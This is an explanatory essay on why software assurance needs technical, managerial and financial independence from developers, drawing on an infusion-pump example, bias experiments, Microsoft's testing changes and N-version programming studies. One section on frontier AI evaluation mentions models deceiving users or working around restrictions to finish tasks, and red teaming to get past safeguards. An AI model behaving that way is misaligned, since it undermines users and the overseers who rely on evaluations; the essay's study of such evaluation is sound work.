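# Independence of software assurance from development pressure, and its use in auditing AI systems

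## What software assurance is and which influences threaten it

Software assurance is the work of gaining justified confidence that a program is safe and does what its users need. It includes testing, review, audit and evaluation. The people who do this work often depend on the software's developers for pay, instructions and information, and engineers have long regarded that dependence as a danger in itself. Since at least the early 1990s, they have divided the remedy into technical, managerial and financial independence. The same division applies to the people who test AI models.

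Suppose a tester works for a company that makes infusion pumps, the bedside machines that feed a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Six days before release, a colleague accidentally pulls out a pump's power cable, and she discovers that the pump sometimes repeats its last dose after a power cut. Her manager runs the release team and has promised hospitals the release date. Any retesting comes out of the release budget. The release team also wrote her test plan, which doesn't cover power cuts, so she would have missed the fault without the accident.

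Development pressure can weaken the tester's work without anyone asking her to lie. Her manager can file the fault as a known issue for the next version, and the directors read his summary. The budget covers two days of retesting instead of the two weeks needed to do it thoroughly, so she rechecks only the case she has already seen. The test plan was already flawed because the developers wrote it, and they overlooked power cuts in the tests just as they had in the software. Without the incident with the cable, she would have reported in good faith that the pump had passed.

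Development pressure is the influence of schedule, cost, sales and loyalty to the design on people who should judge the product impartially. It reaches an assurer through the person she reports to, her funding, and the ideas and tools she adopts from the developers.

Development pressure tends to be strongest when checking matters most. A committee of the US National Research Council, which reported in 1993 on the software of the Space Shuttle, made this point in the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*. When an undiscovered error would have serious consequences, the software has changed a lot and the deadline is critical, managers ought to widen the checking regardless of expense, but the deadline and the budget together can push them to cut it. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus of an international examining board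 for software testers, lists time pressure first among the reasons for human error. A tight schedule can therefore add faults while removing some of the work that would have found them. ISTQB also warns that colleagues may blame testers for delays or for bringing bad news. Both texts record the judgement of practitioners and give no figures for how often any of this happens.

### The kinds of checking

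NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) defines software assurance as the level of confidence that software is free of vulnerabilities, whether deliberate or accidental, and works as intended. Engineers also use the term for the work that produces this confidence, and the names for the different kinds of work are easy to confuse.

Testing looks for defects in a product and judges its quality. It includes running the software, as when the tester pulls the pump's plug, but ISTQB also counts reading the code and the requirements. In the same syllabus, quality assurance concerns the process, on the idea that people who follow a good process correctly will produce a good product. A quality assurance specialist at the pump company would ask why the firm's planning procedure doesn't prompt anyone to consider a power loss. *SWEBOK v4*, a guide to the accepted body of knowledge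 in software engineering, uses the term more broadly, to cover both the process and the product. The National Academies committee thought that an assessor needs to look at both, because a review of the process alone misses problems and an exhaustive review of the product costs too much.

Verification checks that a system matches its specification, and validation checks that it meets the need it was built for. NASA describes the difference as "you built it right" against "you built the right thing". If the pump's specification calls for it to resume at the set rate when power returns, verification checks whether it does, and validation checks whether nurses would be better served by a pump that stopped and sounded an alarm. Even the reference works blur the two. *SWEBOK v4* explains validation as building the right product, then quotes a formal definition that requires the system to satisfy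 "specified requirements", which sounds much like verification. The committee of 1993 observed that practitioners had stopped trying to separate them and used the single term "V&V".

The difference still matters for independence because verification checks the product against a document that the developers may well have written, or at least interpreted. An assessor who takes that document as given can confirm that the pump conforms to it, but will not discover errors in the document itself.

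An audit examines a product or a process against fixed criteria, such as a standard or a contract. NASA gives four alternative definitions of "audit", all of which include the word "independent", but a note below them allows an organisation to audit itself. The pump company could therefore audit its own release and call the audit independent under NASA's definition, so readers learn little from the word alone. *SWEBOK v4* adds that rules often require a third party to carry out audits to secure independence.

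Evaluation is the loosest of these terms. In software engineering, it is one method of verification and validation, along with analysis, review, inspection and testing. In AI, it has become the usual term for measuring what a model can do and how it behaves. An assessor is a person, team or organisation that does any of this work.

### Three kinds of independence

Technical independence means that the assessor uses people who did not build the system, forms its own understanding of the problem, and does not rely on the developer's tools without checking them. Managerial independence means that the assessor answers to a separate organisation, chooses what to examine and how, and reports without needing the developer's approval. Financial independence means that someone other than the developer controls the assessor's budget.

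The pump tester has none of the three, and giving her one would not supply the others. With her own budget, she could retest for two weeks, but she would still follow a test plan that omits power cuts and hand the results to the head of the release team.

The National Academies' Shuttle committee set out this division in its 1993 report, in a chapter on definitions that it included because its members and NASA had been using the same terms differently. NASA used "embedded" for almost the entire development process, while the committee meant only a contractor's checks on its own work. The committee called independence the most misunderstood feature of independent verification and validation, and its findings show that an office can have one kind of independence without another. The safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the director of the centre, outside the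 Shuttle programme, so the committee counted it as managerially independent. But the Shuttle programme paid for part of the office's checking, so the committee did not count it as financially independent.

The other main source is standard 1012 of the IEEE, the international body of electrical and electronics engineers. Its 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005) defines independent verification and validation as the work of an organisation that is "technically, managerially, and financially independent of the development organization". It cites a 1990 IEEE glossary for this definition, so the idea seems to be older than the Shuttle report. *SWEBOK v4* quotes the same words from the 2016 edition, and NASA's standard contains them too.

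The IEEE's board approved the current edition, IEEE 1012-2024, in November 2024, and it was published in August 2025. IEEE (2025) describes the standard as covering systems, software and hardware, including reused and off-the-shelf components. It sets requirements by integrity level, a grade that reflects how much harm a failure could do. The keywords in IEEE (2025) still include independent verification and validation, as well as artificial intelligence and machine learning.

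A developer can follow IEEE's 2004 edition without an independent assessor. The edition does not assign the checking to any particular organisation, and it explains the three kinds of independence in a purely informative annex. Any duty to use an independent assessor generally comes from regulations or from other standards imposed on the project.

### Competence, honesty, objectivity and access

Independence describes an assessor's position and is separate from the assessor's competence. An outsider can determine most of an assessor's independence from an organisation chart, a contract and a budget.

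Competence is the knowledge and skill to find what is wrong. An accountant hired by the hospitals to inspect the pump's code might have no ties to the manufacturer and still notice nothing. The pump's programmers would do better, even though they have no independence. According to ISTQB, independence does not replace familiarity, and developers efficiently find many of the defects in their own code. The Shuttle committee likewise thought an effective independent team needed members who knew the system or had the background to learn it quickly.

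Honesty means reporting what one found. A team that shares a boss and a set of checklists with the developers can be scrupulously honest, but the National Academies committee wrote that whatever independence such a team has comes solely from its own "diligence and integrity". An outside laboratory under no pressure can still invent its results out of laziness. Even when the tester honestly tells her manager about the repeated dose, the directors may never hear about it.

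Objectivity, which people often confuse with independence, means weighing the evidence without regard to what one would like to find. A consultant who has no stake in the pump but decided years ago that its manufacturer makes bad products is independent but not objective. A programmer who examines her own code dispassionately comes close to being objective without being independent. How close she can come is uncertain, since NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*, a chapter of the agency's software handbook, holds that development teams can never be completely objective about their own work. *SWEBOK v4* treats objectivity as the thing that matters in critical systems and organisational independence as a possible way to protect it. That order seems right. The standards probably concentrate on who pays an assessor and who reads her report first because a customer or regulator can find these things out,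 whereas nobody can inspect her state of mind.

Access is what the assessor gets to see and use, such as code, design documents, staff and the working system. The pump tester has nearly all of it. A university researcher who buys a second-hand pump and probes it from the outside is very independent but has almost no access. Independence can reduce access, because distance from the developers tends to mean distance from what they know. ISTQB lists isolation from the development team among the drawbacks of independent testing. Independent assessors also still need the developers' help. At NASA, they build their own understanding of a project from concept studies and requirements that the development team hands over, and the agency's standard makes the project responsible for supplying that information. A developer can therefore affect an assessor's conclusions by deciding what to show it, even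 without controlling its staff or budget.

### Frontier AI models and the people who evaluate them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. The same model can write software, analyse documents, hold a conversation and carry out long tasks on a computer. To make one, a company trains a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, on huge amounts of text and other data. The company then trains it further to follow instructions and complete tasks.

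Nobody writes a frontier model's behaviour line by line. The pump's developers can state exactly what it must do after a power cut, but no comparable document covers everything a frontier model might do in response to everything people might ask of it. Verification therefore has fewer stated requirements to check against, and much of the work is nearer to validation, which means judging whether the model is safe for the uses and misuses it will meet.

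Evaluators measure an AI model's dangerous capabilities by setting it tasks, such as breaking into a test network or planning a hazardous laboratory procedure, and scoring the results. They also study its behavior, for example whether it deceives its user or works around a restriction when doing so would help it finish a task. In red teaming, they act as attackers and try to get past the safeguards that should make the model refuse harmful requests. Some evaluations also cover the company's own precautions, such as software that monitors the model. Standards bodies have begun to document this work. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives an overview of testing AI systems and is part of a series that also covers verification and validation, red teaming, and generative systems that respond to prompts.

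A basic principle of testing, as stated by ISTQB, is that tests can show that defects are present but cannot prove that there are none. With an AI model, the result also depends on how hard the evaluator tries. A model that fails a hacking task at the first attempt may succeed with better tools, clearer instructions or fifty more attempts. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluator stopped early. A company with a release date has a reason to conclude that the model lacks the ability, and evaluators who share its schedule may not get the time to check whether more effort would change the result.

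Three groups do most of the evaluating of AI systems. Staff of the company that built the model usually have the most access and the least independence, so their position is roughly that of the pump tester. Outside organisations that specialise in evaluating advanced AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, have their own managers and choose their own staff, but they can examine an unreleased model only if the developer gives them access. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute get their funding from the state, but they too have relied on the companies' cooperation to examine models before release.

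## Why builders should not be the only judges of their work

The pump tester was competent and honest, and the pump still came within days of release with a fault that nobody had thought to look for. The argument for adding a separate assessor has four premises:

1. Builders share the assumptions that produced their errors.
2. People who want a result read the evidence towards it without noticing.
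3. People who see bad news may have reason not to report it.
4. A separate assessor suffers less from all three problems.

If these premises are true, builders should not be the only judges of whether their product is fit and safe, though they should still test their own work. The evidence for the premises is uneven. Experimenters have studied the biased reading of evidence closely, though mostly outside software, while the claim that people suppress bad news rests largely on experience and opinion.

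### Builders share the assumptions behind their errors

The pump's developers overlooked power cuts in the software and again in the test plan. *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000), a conference paper, argues for independent checking and repeats the IEEE's reason for technical independence, that it helps catch "subtle errors overlooked by those too close to the solution". The paper extends the point to requirements, since someone who had no part in drafting them doesn't have to defend them and can more easily call them vague or incomplete.

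One objection is that builders' familiarity with the code also helps them find its faults, as ISTQB points out, and that outsiders have blind spots too. *Racing Against the Clock* (Edbert, Codabux and Verdecchia, 2025) summarises an experiment by Salman and colleagues in which 42 graduate students, asked to write functional tests, tended to write ones that confirmed what they already believed. An outside tester who writes tests to match the pump's specification could easily do the same.

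Builders should stay involved in judging their work, but their judgment is not sufficient. An outside reviewer can miss many problems and still be useful, as long as they are not all the same ones the builders miss. There is therefore reason to add an outside reviewer, but how much she contributes has to be measured, because separate teams share more mistakes than chance would produce.

### People read evidence towards the result they want

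Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five short cases for which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company in each case had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The gap is modest, but the client was fictional, the auditors had nothing to gain by pleasing it, and they had just signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias".

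A second experiment offered money for accuracy. The researchers divided 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side, and gave everyone the same information about a company for sale. The agents advised their own side on the price. Each agent also wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and was told to be as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent who came within $3 million of that earned an extra $3. The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

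How the agents were paid made no significant difference to these private figures. Some received a flat fee, some a payment that depended on the sale price, and some the chance of further business from their client. Those on the flat fee still favoured their client, though they gained nothing by it and risked losing the accuracy bonus. With only 56 agents spread over six combinations of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. In a field trial in India, auditors reported more truthfully after a change in how they were chosen and paid. But the experiment suggests that taking a side can be enough to bias someone's judgement. A third experiment, in which every agent got a flat fee, produced the same pattern, with averages of $16.5 million and $11.3 million.

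The agents knew that their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. In the second experiment, the sellers' agents thought it had raised their valuations by about $0.9 million, and the buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together, these estimates account for about $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million. In the third experiment, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

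These agents were mostly young people playing a role for an afternoon, with no professional reputation at stake. Moore and colleagues concede that nobody in their studies faced punishment for fraud, and that agents may have kept their private figures in line with their public ones just to look consistent. Working professionals who believe the job is real might do better.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested such professionals. They recruited forensic psychologists and psychiatrists by offering free training in two standard instruments for rating offenders, followed by paid work scoring case files. Three weeks later, 108 of them came back to do the scoring. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, a lawyer then spoke to each expert for about 15 minutes, claiming to represent either the prosecution or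 the defence. All the experts then scored the same three main files, and only four guessed that the consultation was staged.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the offenders higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference between the two groups' averages was 0.85 standard deviations. On a checklist for psychopathy, the prosecution's experts scored each offender about three points higher on average. When every prosecution expert was paired with every defence expert, as might happen at a trial, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large in fewer than 3%. The effect was smaller on the second instrument, which leaves less to the scorer's judgement.

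*Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that studies of real court cases can't rule out the possibility that lawyers may simply hire experts who already agree with them. Murrie's experiment largely rules this out because the researchers assigned the sides at random, so any earlier leanings should have been spread across both groups.

The effect doesn't always appear. Some of Murrie's experts showed no bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. Arbiyah and colleagues (2023), in *The use of alternative scenarios in assessing the reliability of victims' statements*, gave students a letter from a prosecutor or a defence lawyer and found no allegiance effect. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked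 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess an ambiguous allegation of child sexual abuse. The side that had supposedly hired them did not significantly affect how credible they rated the allegation (p = 0.060). It did affect which evidence they picked out as important (p = 0.047), with the defence's experts focusing more on evidence against the child's statement. Because the two p-values fall just either side of the usual threshold for significance, little can be concluded from the contrast between them.

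The experiments show why good character is not enough of a safeguard. An honest person reports what she has concluded, but her honesty can't correct a bias she hasn't noticed. The agents in the valuation experiments were told to be impartial and offered a reward for succeeding, but they still fell well short. Penalties for fraud have the same limitation, because they deter only people who know they are misreporting. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their knowledge.

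Asking people to examine themselves doesn't help much either. When Murrie's team sent the experts their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to bias, those in the public sector named private practitioners, and the older and younger experts named each other. More disciplined methods may not be enough. Otzipka and Volbert had half their participants compare each piece of evidence with three competing explanations in a table, and this made no significant difference to their ratings or their choice of evidence.

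None of these experiments involved software, so applying them to the pump company is an inference. The inference is most convincing where a checker has to interpret what she sees. If the pump repeats a dose in one power cut out of 200, someone must decide whether that is a dangerous fault or a rare nuisance, and a manager who has promised a release date could sincerely conclude that it is a nuisance. A test with a clear pass or fail result leaves less room for pressure to sway the judgement, as the more standardised instrument did in Murrie's study.

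### People who see bad news may have reason not to report it

A tester who reports a serious fault six days before release may delay the product, embarrass her manager and take some of the blame. If she says nothing, she will probably face no consequences that week. Arthur and Nance trace the problem to reporting lines, since a company's internal quality staff and its developers eventually answer to the same manager, who must trade quality against cost and schedule. They cite a survey in which systems and software staff ranked politics overriding technical judgement sixth among the risks to a project. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure how often people conceal faults.

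*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers. Among those that measured outcomes, nine found that time pressure went with lower quality and three found the opposite, although several results on both sides were statistically weak. In an experiment on manual testing, students with less time found fewer defects in total but more per hour. In a survey of 226 people about software reviews, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle, more than any other obstacle. These findings broadly support the practitioners' judgement that tight schedules weaken checking.

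Newer studies qualify the earlier findings without overturning them. Edbert and colleagues examined 371 releases of eight open-source projects for technical debt, meaning shortcuts in the code that make later work harder. In some projects the debt grew before more than half of the deadlines, while in others it stayed roughly level. Edbert and colleagues also describe two experiments by Basten and others in which a higher chance of an unrealistic deadline led to better software, apparently because extreme pressure discouraged developers from taking shortcuts. Testers mostly describe deadlines as a burden. Those interviewed for *Testing Is Not Boring* (2025) said that late programming leaves less time for testing, and some participants in *Exploring Emotional Intelligence in Software Testing* (2026) acknowledged that deadlines affect the quality of their testing.

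The findings above concern poor work rather than concealment. The review by Kuutila and colleagues describes an experiment that goes against the premise that pressure leads people to hide problems. In the experiment, by Park and others, people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news and more likely to feel personally responsible for doing so. That makes sense, since a problem becomes more urgent as the time to fix it runs out.

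But a shortage of time is only one part of development pressure. A tester who thinks a problem is urgent may still keep quiet because she knows that reporting it will make her manager look bad. Speaking up may not be enough either. The same review describes a 19-month study of a company whose decision-making board ignored valid objections because it had come to value speed over correctness. It seems safe to say that people may have reason to keep quiet, but nobody in these studies measured how often they do. The case for a separate route for bad news therefore rests mainly on the stakes, since a single unreported fault in a pump could kill a patient.

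### Whether a separate assessor does better

The experiments on bias also cast doubt on the argument's last premise. Moore's auditors worked for a separate firm and still favoured the company that had supposedly hired them. Murrie's experts had no connection with either side until a lawyer talked to them for fifteen minutes, yet they tended to favour that lawyer's side. A separate employer is evidently not enough to prevent bias if the assessor regards the developer as her client.

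The premise is more plausible if the assessor has technical, managerial and financial independence, not just a different employer. The auditors who worked for an investor come closest to this, and they judged the accounts more harshly. The cases had no agreed right answer, so we can't tell whether these auditors were also more accurate. Otzipka and Volbert included a group of court-appointed experts, whose average choice of evidence fell between those of the two opposing sides. But their average did not differ significantly from either side's, so the study only weakly supports the idea that a neutral appointment removes the bias.

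Few studies directly compare independent and non-independent verification of software. Arthur and Nance report an earlier study, led by Arthur, of two development projects that both included verification and validation, only one of them independent. The independent team caught errors a full phase earlier, and removing them took half the effort. But the study covered only two projects, and other differences between them might explain the gap. The 2000 paper, subtitled "A Recipe for Failure", is also advocacy, so its selection of evidence calls for some caution.

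An assessor can also be biased. She may want to find faults to justify her fee, or to stay friendly with a company that might hire her next year. Her judgement should therefore supplement the builders' rather than replace it, because two imperfect judges with different interests are less likely to miss the same fault than two who share a manager and a deadline. The student experiment on manual testing offers some indirect support, with an estimate that several hurried testers working separately would find 71% more defects for the same total effort than testers who took their time. Someone would then have to remove the duplicate reports.

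### The case for making quality everyone's job

Many software engineers, however, have concluded from experience that a separate testing team makes products worse, because developers stop worrying about faults that someone else is paid to find. Testers also have to report each fault to a developer and then check the repair before anyone can release it. These engineers think the people who write the code should test it and answer for its quality.

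Microsoft, the best-known case, had long employed specialist engineers to write tests and build testing tools, about one for every two developers. Gergely Orosz, in *How Microsoft does Quality Assurance (QA)*, recalls working in 2012 on a Skype team with twelve developers and six of these test engineers. When he handed over a finished feature, a tester would find a fault the next day. He would return a fix a few days later, and the tester would find another fault. Some developers thought that even unit tests, which check one small piece of code, were the testers' job. The testers had worked for months on a system for testing the whole product. When the developers joined in, the two groups had it running in two weeks.

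In early 2014, Orosz moved to a Skype team that wanted to release new versions every day. Its managers quietly merged its six developers and three testers, and everyone began to write and test code. Microsoft formally retired the specialist tester role across the company in mid-2014. It moved many testers into general engineering jobs and cut others in a large round of layoffs. Microsoft's own IT department later told its engineers that they must all share responsibility for quality equally.

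Insiders have reported favourable results. Orosz says that his team became much more productive and that arguments over whether to fix a tester's bug stopped. Brian Harry, a senior Microsoft engineer, described in 2017 another product group whose tens of thousands of tests took most of a day to run and sometimes weeks to repair after a legitimate change to the product. The group merged its developers and testers and, over two years, replaced nearly all of these tests with smaller, faster ones. Harry wrote that it was starting to see "improved quality, agility and engineer satisfaction".

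Harry and Orosz both took part in the change and approved of it, so the experiments on bias are a reason for caution about their accounts too. Neither account gives defect counts from before and after the change. Harry's group also changed its tests when it changed its staffing, so it is hard to say how much of any improvement came from merging the roles. Microsoft also kept some separate checking. At Bing, the search engine that seems to have inspired the policy, developers took over the automated tests, but quality staff continued to try out the product as a user would.

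The Microsoft case is evidence against slow hand-offs more than against independence. The test engineers on Orosz's Skype team worked beside the developers, for the same company and towards the same release. They had separate duties but very little independence in the IEEE's sense. Their removal doesn't show what would happen if a company removed an assessor that had its own budget and reported directly to the directors. Developers can also write and run their own tests while someone else judges whether the product is safe to release.

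The whole-team view is strongest for software whose faults do little harm, are easy to see and can be reversed quickly. If a button on a website stops working, the developers may know within minutes and can restore the old version within the hour, while an assessor who needed a week to study the change would only delay the repair. Team size also matters. Google (2016) observed on its testing blog that a separate role makes little sense in a small team, where one person usually does everything, and that people tend to specialise as products and teams grow.

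The view is weak for software whose faults may injure someone before anyone discovers them. Arthur and Nance pass on a list of programs that need independent checking. It includes real-time software that must work every time, and software whose failure could kill people, harm national security or lose a great deal of money. It also includes any program for which finding errors in use would cost more than independent checking. By that last test, the infusion pump needs an independent assessor but the website doesn't. Orosz himself thinks that Windows and Microsoft's tablets need a different approach from software that a company updates every day.

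Only some flaws in frontier AI models can reasonably be left to be found in use. A company that runs its model on its own servers can alter it within hours, so its developers can reasonably fix badly formatted answers as they find them. But if the model would help someone break into a hospital's network, the company might not find out until after the attack. A company that has released its model for anyone to download can't recall the copies.

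## Technical independence: separate people, assumptions and tools

An outside assessor is most useful when she finds faults that the developers missed. If she learns about the pump from the people who built it and runs her tests on their equipment, she will probably miss many of the same faults. Technical independence reduces this risk by requiring that the assessment be done by separate staff, who form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools.

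### The three requirements

Under the definition in IEEE's 2004 edition, a technically independent team uses people "who are not involved in the development of the software". A programmer from another department of the pump company would qualify if she hadn't worked on the software, but she might still share some of the company's assumptions, such as that hospitals always have backup power.

The team must also form its own understanding of the problem and of how the proposed system solves it. The National Academies committee's definition is stricter, requiring the team to do this in all instances and without influence from the developers. No team can follow that literally, because it has to start from requirements and designs that the developers supply, but it can work out for itself what those documents imply.

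*The Role of Independent V&V in Upstream Software Development Processes* (Easterbrook, 1996) describes how analysts did this for the Space Station. The developers had set out in English when a controller should respond to errors on one of the station's main data links, but the sentences combined so many "ands" and "ors" that they were very hard to interpret. The analysts rewrote the conditions as a logic table and then as a formal model, a mathematical description that a program can check for contradictions. The check found a significant number of situations that called for two different responses at once. It turned out that the controller had to perform its tests in the order the document listed them, but the document didn't mention this. Someone who already knew the intended order could easily miss the omission.

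The analysts recommended that the developers also use logic tables, but they did not offer their own tables to replace the original text. Doing so would have involved them in writing the specification they were supposed to check.

Finally, the team must use or develop its own test and analysis tools. IEEE allows exceptions for compilers and similar utilities, and for simulations of the system when a second one would cost too much. The team must then run qualification tests on the shared tool to make sure it has no errors that could mask errors in the software. Off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use are exempt, and the main precaution for these is to check the input data. The National Academies committee also wanted qualification tests for shared test platforms, but its definition does not exempt established tools.

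### How a shared tool can hide a fault from both sides

Suppose the pump's developers test it on a simulator, a program that imitates the hospital's power supply. They assumed that the voltage drops to zero the instant someone pulls out the cable. In reality it falls over a fraction of a second, during which the pump can deliver a dose without recording it. When the power returns, the pump therefore gives the dose again.

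This never happens on the simulator, so the developers' tests pass. An assessor could write her own tests, with a hundred power cuts, and get the same result if she ran them on the same simulator. To qualify the simulator, she could cut the power to a real pump, measure the voltage and compare it with the simulated voltage.

A compiler, which translates source code into instructions that a computer can run, can have a similar effect. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) includes compiler defects among the causes of software faults. If a compiler rounds certain numbers incorrectly, the pump can give wrong doses even though its source code is correct. An assessor who only reads the code will miss the error. If she writes her own program to calculate the correct doses but uses the same compiler, both programs may contain the same rounding error and produce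 the same wrong answers. A different compiler would probably expose the problem.

IEEE's exemption makes sense for a popular compiler, because thousands of other users have had the chance to notice its defects. The exemption would not cover the power simulator, which only the pump company uses.

### Why a second check catches fewer faults than expected

Two sides that share no tools can still miss the same faults, simply because those faults are hard to find.

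Suppose a program contains 1,000 faults and the developers' own checks miss 20% of them, leaving 200. If the assessor also misses 20%, and is no more likely to miss the faults the developers missed than the ones they caught, 40 faults remain.

Now suppose that 100 of the faults are hard and the other 900 are easy, and that each side misses 90% of the hard ones and about 12.2% of the easy ones. Each side still misses 200 faults overall, 90 hard and 110 easy. But the assessor misses 81 of the 90 hard faults that got past the developers, and about 13 of the 110 easy ones. About 94 faults survive, more than twice as many as before.

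The assessor finds 80% of all faults in both cases, but in the second case she finds only about 53% of the faults that the developers missed, which are the ones the customer most needs her to find. A company that judged her by her overall score would overestimate how much protection she gives.

A general formula covers any mix of hard and easy faults. For each fault, let A be the probability that the developers miss it and B the probability that the assessor misses it. For a fault picked at random:

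probability that both miss it = (average of A × average of B) + covariance of A and B

The covariance is positive if the two sides tend to have trouble with the same faults, and negative if each tends to do well on the faults that give the other trouble. In the example it is about 0.054, so the probability that both sides miss a fault is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.054, or about 0.094. The formula assumes that the two sides work separately on each fault. If the assessor asks the developers where to look, both may miss even more faults.

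The formula comes from *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), which models programs rather than assessors. Eckhardt and Lee wanted to know how often separately written versions of a program would fail on the same input. For each input, they considered the proportion of all programmers whose programs would get it wrong. They proved that the probability that two versions fail together is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of this proportion across inputs. The versions therefore fail independently only if practically every input is equally difficult. Real inputs vary a great deal in difficulty. For example, flight software that copes with landing in turbulent wind is harder to write than software for level flight in calm air.

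In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods, which introduced the covariance. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) then applied the model to people looking for faults in a single program. When two testers use the same method, the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative. Repeating a method therefore never does better than it would if the two searches missed faults independently. In practice it does worse, because the faults left after the first search tend to be ones the method is bad at finding.

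If developers and an assessor use different methods, they can miss fewer faults together than they would if their misses were statistically independent. Suppose the program has 500 timing faults and 500 calculation faults. The developers miss 35% of the timing faults and 5% of the calculation faults, and the assessor does the reverse. Each side misses 20% of all the faults, but only about 18 of the 1,000 get past both.

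An assessor should therefore favour methods that work well where the developers' methods work badly, even if she finds fewer faults in total. New people won't achieve this if they apply the same techniques in the same way. The number of surviving faults is an imperfect guide to the danger, since some faults cause failures far more often than others. Littlewood and colleagues obtained similar results when they weighted each fault by how often it makes the program fail.

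### An experiment with 27 versions of one program

Eckhardt and Lee had almost no data on how much difficulty varies in practice. Knight and Leveson published some in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They tested N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. Its supporters expected the versions to fail independently, so a majority would almost never be wrong at once. The cost of writing everything several times limited the method's use, but cheap AI-written code has led people to experiment with it again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

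Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. They also removed ambiguities from the specification, which came from an earlier experiment. Each program then had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers used a different set for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been tested on several million.

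Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. Eight programs failed at once on two cases. Working at different universities did not prevent shared faults, since all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

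About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. To decide whether three points lay on a straight line, some students checked only whether the angle at one of the points was zero, forgetting that it could also be 180 degrees. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson blamed these faults on gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not on the specification. Experience did not obviously help, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several faults that also appeared in other programs.

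Voting among three versions still removed roughly 94% of failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of about 700 per million cases for a single version and about 40 per million for a group of three. If the versions had failed independently, groups of three would have failed only about once per million cases.

The reply was to Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a prominent advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They dismissed the experiment as a small class project with inadequate testing and no strict rules for keeping the programmers apart. They also said their own work had produced different results. In one of their studies, teams wrote six versions in six programming languages. Of the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted, only two were identical to each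 other.

Knight and Leveson answered that the critics' count of identical faults did not show whether the failures were independent, since two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. They found no sign in the published papers that the critics had tested for independence. They also pointed to a NASA project in which four universities produced 20 versions by a method close to the one the critics recommended. Across 921,000 inputs, those versions did not fail independently either.

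This account of the dispute comes from one side, but its main argument is sound. The NASA result is also hard for the critics to dismiss, because one of them, John Kelly, helped produce it. The experiments showed that nobody can assume separately written programs fail independently, but not how much extra versions help. A 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues found clear evidence that several versions can be more reliable than one, but no agreement on how much more.

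For the most critical systems, testing may never show whether the assumption of independence holds. Regulators of civil aircraft require some systems to suffer no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify the assumption at that level of reliability.

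### From program versions to assessors

Some parts of a problem are hard for almost everyone who writes or checks a program. If a programmer and an assessor both forget that an angle can be 180 degrees, the program will mishandle that case and the tests will leave it out. Knight and Leveson thought that people who construct test data probably make many of the same errors as programmers. They cited Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight program versions, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together.

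In one experiment on one radar problem, programs failed together about ten times as often as chance would produce. That figure can't be applied to a pump's developers and its assessor, because the overlap between them could be larger or smaller.

Assessors also have more freedom than programmers who write rival versions. Each programmer has to solve the whole problem, including the hard parts, while an assessor can read the code, build a model as the Space Station analysts did, or generate random inputs. Knight and Leveson's random inputs exposed the straight-line fault without anyone having to think of the case in advance. But someone still has to know the right answer for each input. The researchers took theirs from the 28th program, and they acknowledged that they would have missed a fault common to all 28.

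Using a different computer or compiler can also help. One student forgot to set a result on one path through the program, and none of the compilers in the experiment detected the omission. The program then used whatever value was already in memory, which made it fail on 607 of the million cases. Some systems clear that memory automatically, so a developer and an assessor with different equipment might see different behaviour and investigate.

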